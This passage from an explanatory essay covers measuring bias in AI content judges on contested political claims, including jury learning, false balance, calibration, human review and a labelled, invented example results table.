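Reporting a range doesn't help a system that must either block a message or let it through. *Jury Learning* lets the person running the classifier choose whose judgments decide by specifying a jury, such as six men and six women with a certain mix of races or political views. The model has learned how each annotator in its training data tends to rate comments. It draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating of the new text, and takes the median of the juries' average ratings.

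In one study, moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. On average, their 16 juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's labels. Changes were more common on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose label changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

Some of these labels may have changed because the jury model was more accurate than the standard classifier, rather than because of who was on the juries. Its average error in predicting ordinary combined labels was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the classifier. A fairer test would have used the jury model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with a jury that matched the original annotators.

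The most useful feature for reporting may be the search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. If replacing one Democrat with one Republican changes the label on a post, readers should know that the label is fragile. But the jurors' votes on a new political claim are only the model's predictions, based on how people rated older comments, and these predictions could be less accurate for one party than for the other.

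The paper also warns that someone could deliberately choose a biased jury, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid responsibility for its own decisions. It recommends publishing the jury's composition so that people affected by the labels can object to it.

### Does a range create false balance?

Suppose a report states that between 40% and 95% of posts about a stolen 2020 election are misinformation, depending on the raters' party. The figures might describe the raters accurately, but a reader could conclude that the facts are in doubt. Journalists call this false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one. *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on science reporting, calls it a bias that usually comes from trying to avoid bias, and argues that coverage should follow the weight of the evidence.

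This is a good objection to reporting a range for every contested claim. The answer is to use ranges only for questions that the evidence leaves open, which depends on why people disagree:

- **The record is clear, but partisans dispute it.** The evidence should determine the factual label, whatever the raters believe. A developer can report how many raters rejected the evidence, but as a finding about the raters.
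- **The evidence is incomplete or the wording is ambiguous.** Specialists should label the claim, with "cannot tell" as an option. If "voter ID laws suppress votes" is true on one reading and unsupported on another, the report should show the result for each reading.
- **People agree on the facts but not on the harm.** Here a range across political groups is appropriate, unless the safety policy already settles the question.

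Fleisig and colleagues similarly distinguish tasks that need experts from tasks where everyone in a community should have a say. They also recommend stating in advance which disagreements are acceptable. In their example, people could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat".

Someone has to decide which claims are settled, and that decision can be politically skewed. Developers can limit this risk by publishing the list of settled claims, with the evidence for each, before they run the judge. They can also show whether the main result changes when they remove doubtful claims from the list.

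An explicit explanation may help readers more than a lopsided count of opinions. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes three experiments in which 887 people watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The researchers found no evidence that a debate between five advocates of science and one denier protected viewers better than a debate with three on each side. However, a short warning about false balance before the debate reduced the denier's influence. A results table differs greatly from a television debate, and the conclusions apply mainly to university students. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that "95% of experts reject this claim" is enough, and could add a sentence saying that the raters disagree but the evidence is clear.

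### Confidence and human review

Many judges can give a probability that their label is correct. A judge is well calibrated if these probabilities match its accuracy. For example, it should be right on about 90% of the items where it is 90% confident. The six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident, averaging 94% confidence but 74% accuracy.

Temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant T, and converts the result back. With T = 6, a confidence of 99% becomes 68%. Hu chose T for each model using items with known labels, and the values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The adjustment doesn't change any labels, because a probability above one half stays above one half.

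About half of Hu's items were harmful, so an adjustment based on them can't be applied unchanged to ordinary posts. If 10% of posts are harmful, an adjusted probability of harm of 68% corresponds to a real probability of about 19%. Developers should fit T on a random sample of the content that the judge will evaluate.

Reports should also say what a judge's probability refers to. If 60% of raters call a claim unsafe, a judge that predicts the majority label should assign "unsafe" a probability close to 100%, while a judge that predicts a random rater's answer should assign it 60%. Both can be well calibrated, but only the second probability shows that raters disagree.

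Confidence can also help decide which items people should check. When Hu removed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. The benefit depends on whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. For Gemma 2, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo 2 was still wrong on 24.7% of the remaining items. OLMo 2 had one of the two lowest calibration errors of the six models before the adjustment, so a relatively low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model is less confident when it is wrong.

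All four guard models in the study wrongly flagged fewer acceptable items than the general-purpose models did on average, and they were better calibrated. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. The models are fairly small and old, and the benchmarks were not about contested political claims, so current judges may have quite different error rates.

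For contested claims, a developer needs to send people both the items where the automated judge has low confidence and those where raters are likely to split. Low confidence alone won't identify all of the second kind, because a judge can assign high confidence to a label that half of raters reject. One careful reviewer may be enough for the low-confidence items, but the items likely to split raters need a politically mixed panel and a written policy, since a single reviewer would only replace the judge's label with their own opinion. The developer should also report how many of each side's posts went to review and how often the judge was wrong on the rest.

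### An example of a results table

The table below continues the invented example. For each side, the judge labelled 11,000 posts, and a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans labelled a random 1,000 of them under a written policy. The developer had settled the clear factual questions beforehand, so the two parties' labels differ only on the remaining questions. Intervals are at the 95% level, and the harm rates come from PPI++.

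| | Left-coded posts | Right-coded posts | Gap, right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 13.0% | 19.3% | +6.3 |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) | 0.00 |
| Specificity | 0.95 (0.94 to 0.96) | 0.88 (0.86 to 0.90) | −0.07 |
| **Harm rate, panel's labels** | **10.0% (8.6 to 11.4)** | **10.0% (8.4 to 11.6)** | **0.0 (−2.1 to +2.1)** |
| Range across three judges and two prompts | 9.2% to 10.9% | 9.0% to 11.3% | −1.2 to +1.4 |
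| Harm rate, Democratic raters' labels | 9.0% | 12.0% | +3.0 (+0.9 to +5.1) |
| Harm rate, Republican raters' labels | 11.0% | 8.0% | −3.0 (−5.1 to −0.9) |
| Posts on which the two parties' majorities differ | 4% | 6% | +2 |

The panel found no difference in harm rates between left-coded and right-coded posts, and a gap much larger than two points is unlikely. Reporting only the flagged rates would mislead readers, because right-coded posts were flagged about one and a half times as often. Changing the judge or the prompt barely affects the estimated gap, but changing the raters does, because each party's raters find more harm in the other side's posts. The developer can therefore report that a balanced panel found equal harm rates, but not that the two sides' posts are equally harmful by everyone's standards.

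The table also shows that the judge wrongly flags 12% of acceptable right-coded posts and 5% of acceptable left-coded ones. Correcting the harm rate does not help the people whose posts the judge wrongly flagged. Before using this judge to block content, the developer should check whether the difference remains under each party's labels and, if it does, look for the cause with matched pairs and rewritten posts.
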